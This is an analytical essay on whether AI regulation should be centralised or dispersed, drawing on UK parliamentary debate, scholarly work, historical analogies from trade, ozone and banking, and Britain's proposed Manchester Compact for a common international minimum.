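Britain has at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026). Holmes, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for an AI law, argues in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now* that several regulators without expertise in AI "in reality look like no competent regulator at all".

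In September 2026, Alex Sobel, chair of the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights, called for a single AI regulator to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Earlier that month, the campaign organisation Open Rights Group had proposed an independent watchdog that could require audits and block AI deployments (MLex, *UK urged to create independent AI watchdog by privacy campaign group*, 2026).

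Sobel also wants the law to cover the whole supply chain and life cycle. A central authority can therefore act at many scales and stages, like the imaginary labour ministry that governed hiring tools by itself, but it does not disperse power among several bodies.

A new regulator would not solve every problem the committee heard about. The emphasis at a February hearing was on closer cooperation and more money, and a single regulator would need money too. Official opinion has also changed. In 2020 a committee on standards in public life concluded that Britain did not need a new AI regulator and that existing ones should adapt, according to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*.

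In the United States, the best-known proposal for a central authority came from industry. Mulligan and Bamberger (2025), in *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance*, recount how OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and be able to withdraw the licence. In January 2024, four senators argued that oversight divided among agencies would be "ripe for exploitation" by very rich companies. By May 2025, Altman was asking for one "light touch" federal framework instead of differing state laws.

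Both of Altman's proposals would centralise governance. The first would let a government stop a project, while the second would mainly spare companies from stricter rules elsewhere. A central authority can govern more or less firmly than many separate bodies, depending on the powers that legislators give it.

### Six considerations from international history

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) weigh six considerations and look for lessons in the history of other international institutions. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade rules, for example, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

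| Consideration | What it favours | Historical example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | A central body | Negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules |
| Efficiency and participation | A central body | Separate environmental agreements need separate meetings and reports, which strain poorer countries |
| Slowness and brittleness | Many bodies | Tariff talks took 8 months among 19 countries in 1947, but 91 months among 125 parties from 1986 |
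| Breadth against depth | Many bodies | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property between institutions until they got their way |
| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Many trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but over decades |

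Several of these considerations can favor either arrangement. Lobbyists can capture one central body more cheaply than twelve, but a large company can send staff to all twelve, which a small charity cannot do. Forum shopping can also help a good cause. Campaigners for a ban on landmines left a stalled United Nations forum and won the Ottawa Treaty of 1997. Its strict ban binds only the countries that joined, which do not include the United States, China or Russia, the three largest military powers.

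The dilemma of breadth and depth matters most for grave risks, because a body meant to prevent disasters would need both strict rules and wide membership, and a central body tends to get only one. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed institution with a manageable remit could do good, but that locking in a poor one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend watching whether existing bodies contradict one another, coordinate, and fill gaps without being told to.

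The gaps were still wide in 2024, when the United Nations counted seven leading international AI initiatives. Only seven countries, the members of the G7, had joined them all, and more than a hundred had joined none. Chesterman (2026) cites this count in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a later book by Maas, and disclosed having worked for the body that produced the count.

Chesterman's main objection is that debates about institutional design neglect power. A few companies decide which advanced models to build and when to release them. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, governments committed to making their technology laws consistent with human rights, but only "called on" companies to respect those rights. An international AI body would also have difficulty holding companies to its rules, because it could usually do so only through the governments of the countries where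 they operate. Cihon and colleagues had already acknowledged that the real problem might be geopolitical and that a central body could add a layer of complexity without solving it.

### What happened with ozone, climate and banks

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of a common international rule that worked. Chesterman calls it "arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history". Relatively few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, and the protocol restricted trade with non-members, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join.

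Climate change involves almost every industry, and governments have made slower progress on it. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. Separate treaties also worked against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree to cut them.

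While the main climate talks were stuck, a separate partnership led by the United States obtained voluntary promises from countries that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. But voluntary schemes can also delay binding ones, as the regulation scholar Robert Gorwa warns in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Exploring Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Gorwa observes that after years of corporate responsibility programmes, "the climate crisis is still here". This is only weak evidence against the programmes, since emissions might have been higher without them.

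Banking is a clearer example of forum shopping. In 2007 Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, switched to a different type of banking licence, which moved it to a different federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office was funded by fees from the companies it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Two other large lenders under its supervision, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. Lenders under other supervisors failed too, so the choice of supervisor cannot explain the whole crisis.

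Better evidence comes from state-licensed American banks, which federal and state supervisors take turns inspecting. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) compared their ratings of the same banks and found that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The law fixed the rotation, so the difference is unlikely to come from the banks. Two regulators can therefore apply the same rule quite differently.

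Financial regulators also use common minimums. Since 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, has set minimum levels of capital for international banks. It has no legal power, so each country writes the minimum into its own rules and may demand more, as Switzerland does of its largest banks. The 2008 crisis exposed the weakness of this arrangement, because the minimum was too low and banks that met it were in trouble in many countries at the same time.

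### A fractured field

In the 2023 chapter *Barriers to Regulating AI*, Lee, Orr and colleagues accept much of the complaint about fragmentation but reject the usual solution. They find AI regulation fragmented in its definitions, interventions and outcomes.

People use "AI" for many techniques and purposes, often without saying which they mean. Most attention goes to models, so rules can miss the badly paid workers who prepare the data. Because the subject is broad, governments and companies tend to rely on general principles. A survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that they agreed on themes such as transparency, fairness and privacy. Lee and colleagues found few examples of successful regulation based on such principles.

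The interventions differ in who makes them, whom they target and whether they are binding. Self-regulation is the most common form, which benefits large technology companies because a wide choice of voluntary codes makes binding law look less necessary. Private rule-makers also avoid duties that usually apply to the state, such as keeping public records and answering freedom-of-information requests.

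Engineers are then left to turn vague principles into technical limits, though many would prefer detailed standards. Courts have to settle what ambiguous rules mean, but litigation favours those who can afford it. A large company can treat fines and legal fees as a cost of business, while a person harmed by its system may not be able to pay for one case.

Gaps in the law also leave many people without its protection. European data protection law gives people rights against decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Lee and colleagues describe an Uber driver who claimed an algorithm had unfairly dismissed him and lost in a Dutch court because a person had made the final decision. (In 2023 an appeal court sided with several drivers, finding that the human involvement was little more than symbolic.) A supermarket could try the same defence by having a recruiter click "reject" on each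 of 280 applications.

Lee and colleagues argue against a single set of rules, though they understand why this account might suggest one. They borrow the idea of "repair" from the information scientist Steven Jackson, who studies the work that keeps systems going through breakdowns. A breakdown shows how a system really works and whom it fails. On this view, "plastering over" the fractures would hide that information, and a uniform rule would overlook harms that fall mainly on particular groups.

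### Whether the fractures should last

Lee and colleagues are right that breakdowns are informative. For example, New York's auditors do not have to examine age, so a complaint from an applicant over fifty reveals a need that the standard audit missed. This is a good reason to study the gap before closing it, but not to leave it open, because repair normally ends with something that works better.

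Their own evidence also counts against lasting fragmentation. In their account, fragmentation benefits large companies and hurts engineers with vague instructions and people who cannot afford a lawsuit. Those effects would continue if governance stayed fragmented.

The point about particular groups supports rules that vary from place to place, and such rules are compatible with a common duty. A law could require every provider to find out which groups its hiring tool may harm where employers use it, and to test for those harms. The test might cover caste in India and Māori names in New Zealand. A place without this duty would not protect the groups at risk there.

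Lee and colleagues' argument justifies local variation above a common minimum. They defend keeping fractures only "in some, though not all, instances", and say that the values on which guidelines agree may become the basis of powerful regulation, given oversight and enforcement. Their conclusion that harmonised approaches are "unrealistic" goes further than these passages support.

A stronger version of their worry is that the companies and ministries with the most staff would probably draft the minimum, and they might leave out harms they have never suffered. A minimum can also become a maximum, as it would if American federal law blocked stricter state laws. The people affected therefore need a way to have the minimum revised, and local authorities need the freedom to set stricter rules.

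### Building on existing agencies

Mulligan and Bamberger oppose a central AI regulator because companies use AI in many industries that already have expert regulators, whereas flying was a distinct industry when Congress set up an aviation agency in 1958. They also warn that a company could use a general AI rule to argue that it is exempt from a stricter rule for its own field.

They also consider regulatory capture especially likely. A regulator overseeing only a few rich companies with similar interests would hear mainly from those companies, whereas an agency that oversees many industries hears from competing ones.

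Their alternative, "governance-by-design", starts from the observation that engineers make policy decisions when they write code. Whoever sets a hiring tool's cut-off, for instance, decides how many capable people it may reject. Mulligan and Bamberger want designers to protect people's rights and keep such choices visible and adjustable. They also want agencies to combine knowledge of their field with technical skill, and the public to take part throughout a system's life. One of their examples is the US Census Bureau, which published sample data processed with different privacy settings so that outsiders could see how each setting would affect them.

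They find much of this approach in President Joe Biden's policies. An executive order of October 2023 encouraged agencies to use their existing powers over AI and began a drive to recruit technical staff, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology supplied shared methods for assessing risk. Under this model, agencies keep their authority while drawing on knowledge provided by central bodies.

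President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on the first day of his new term. A statute would have been harder to undo, though Congress could write one for existing agencies as easily as for a new one. Mulligan was a senior technology official in the Biden White House, which may have influenced the favorable assessment of the policies.

The proposal suits the hiring tool if the responsible agency acts, which Britain's equality regulator was slow to do. Like the British approach, it is weak on general-purpose models, because no employment or medical agency is responsible when a developer tests a model that can break into computer networks. A specialist regulator might fall under the industry's influence, but without one there may be nobody to stop the test.

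### Dispersal by design

Some writers who favour many centres of governance still criticise the present arrangement. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, call it an "incoherent patchwork". They blame lawmakers for treating AI as a product in one law and as a platform or infrastructure in the next. They propose a federal, polycentric system in which people, states and companies check one another's power and that of advanced AI systems. They count these systems as a fourth actor in society, without calling them persons. Their design assumes a liberal democracy, so it offers little guidance on an agreement with China.

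*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) suggests a more practical middle way, in which regulators keep their own rules but deliberately make them overlap, for example by adopting the same technical standards. If the ten authorities in the earlier example accepted one audit, the start-up would pay $50,000 instead of $500,000. Companies would also gain less from forum shopping, because the rules would differ less. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and multinational companies certainly gain from consistent rules, but small companies may gain more relative to their size. A shared audit carries the same danger that the Basel rules exposed, because any fault it missed would go undetected in all ten places.

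### When one weak point is enough

How much variation is tolerable depends on how far the harm can spread. Suppose 20 equally sized countries each check hiring tools and, once a year, a project that could cause a worldwide disaster. The table compares three situations, assuming the checks succeed or fail independently.

| Share of faults that the countries catch | Faulty hiring tools missed, on average | Chance that at least one disastrous project gets through in a year |
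|---|---|---|
| 19 catch 99%, one catches 50% | 3.5% | 59% |
| 19 catch 99.9%, one catches 50% | 2.6% | 51% |
| All 20 catch 99% | 1.0% | 18% |

The chance in the first row is 1 − 0.99¹⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.59. Making the 19 careful countries ten times more reliable reduces it only to about 0.51, while bringing the weak country up to their original standard reduces it to about 0.18. If forum shopping moved all 20 projects to the weak country, at least one would almost certainly get through.

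For the hiring tool, one country's failure mainly hurts its own applicants, and other countries can learn from it. Rules can therefore vary between countries, above a minimum that also protects people where regulation is weak. Some harms fall in between, as when one provider sells the same biased model in forty countries. But a model that can help someone start a pandemic, or copy itself beyond its developer's control, threatens people everywhere. For these risks even an 18 per cent chance is far too high, so a common minimum has to be strict and apply everywhere.

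Several regulators are safer than one if a project needs approval from all of them, but more dangerous if approval from any one is enough. Suppose each of three regulators wrongly approves 10 per cent of dangerous projects, independently of the others. Requiring approval from all three would reduce that share to 0.1³, or one in a thousand, while requiring approval from only one would raise it to 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. Requiring all three approvals would also block more safe projects. If each regulator independently refused 10 per cent of them, together they would block about 27 per cent.

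The critics are right that somebody must be able to stop a dangerous project wherever it takes place. A national government can stop one on its own territory, as the US Commerce Department showed when it suspended Claude Fable 5, but it has no such authority over a developer abroad. Chesterman thinks the main gap in global governance is the lack of international red lines on uncontrollable AI.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

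Britain is trying to negotiate a common minimum. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, to be agreed while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
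- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors

The UK AI Security Institute is to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham hopes for agreement at the summit in November 2027 but accepts that governments may have to start introducing safeguards sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

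Nobody yet knows how to guarantee the first guardrail, human control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. Until someone devises a convincing test, governments could agree to require human control but disagree about whether a particular model meets the requirement.

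The outline also lets experts check developers but does not specify who could stop a project that failed the check. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the power to stop a project would have to come from national legislation or a later treaty.

Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that the plan needs the United States and China on board. Both belong to the G20, and most developers of the most capable models are based in one or the other. This concentration makes AI more like the ozone problem, which also involved few producers, than like climate change. But the two countries could demand weaker terms in return for joining, as happened in Paris. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this problem by putting countries that stayed out at a disadvantage. Restricting access to advanced chips might do the same for AI, since American export controls already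 limit who can buy them, but the United States would have to agree to use the controls that way.

Burnham would leave the British AI law until afterwards, and it still has no timetable. The government's reply to the human rights committee on 20 November stressed the role of existing regulators. Britain is therefore asking other countries to accept independent checks on developers that it has not written into a dedicated law of its own. Legislating first would give the other G20 members a working example, though developers might move elsewhere if those members did not follow.
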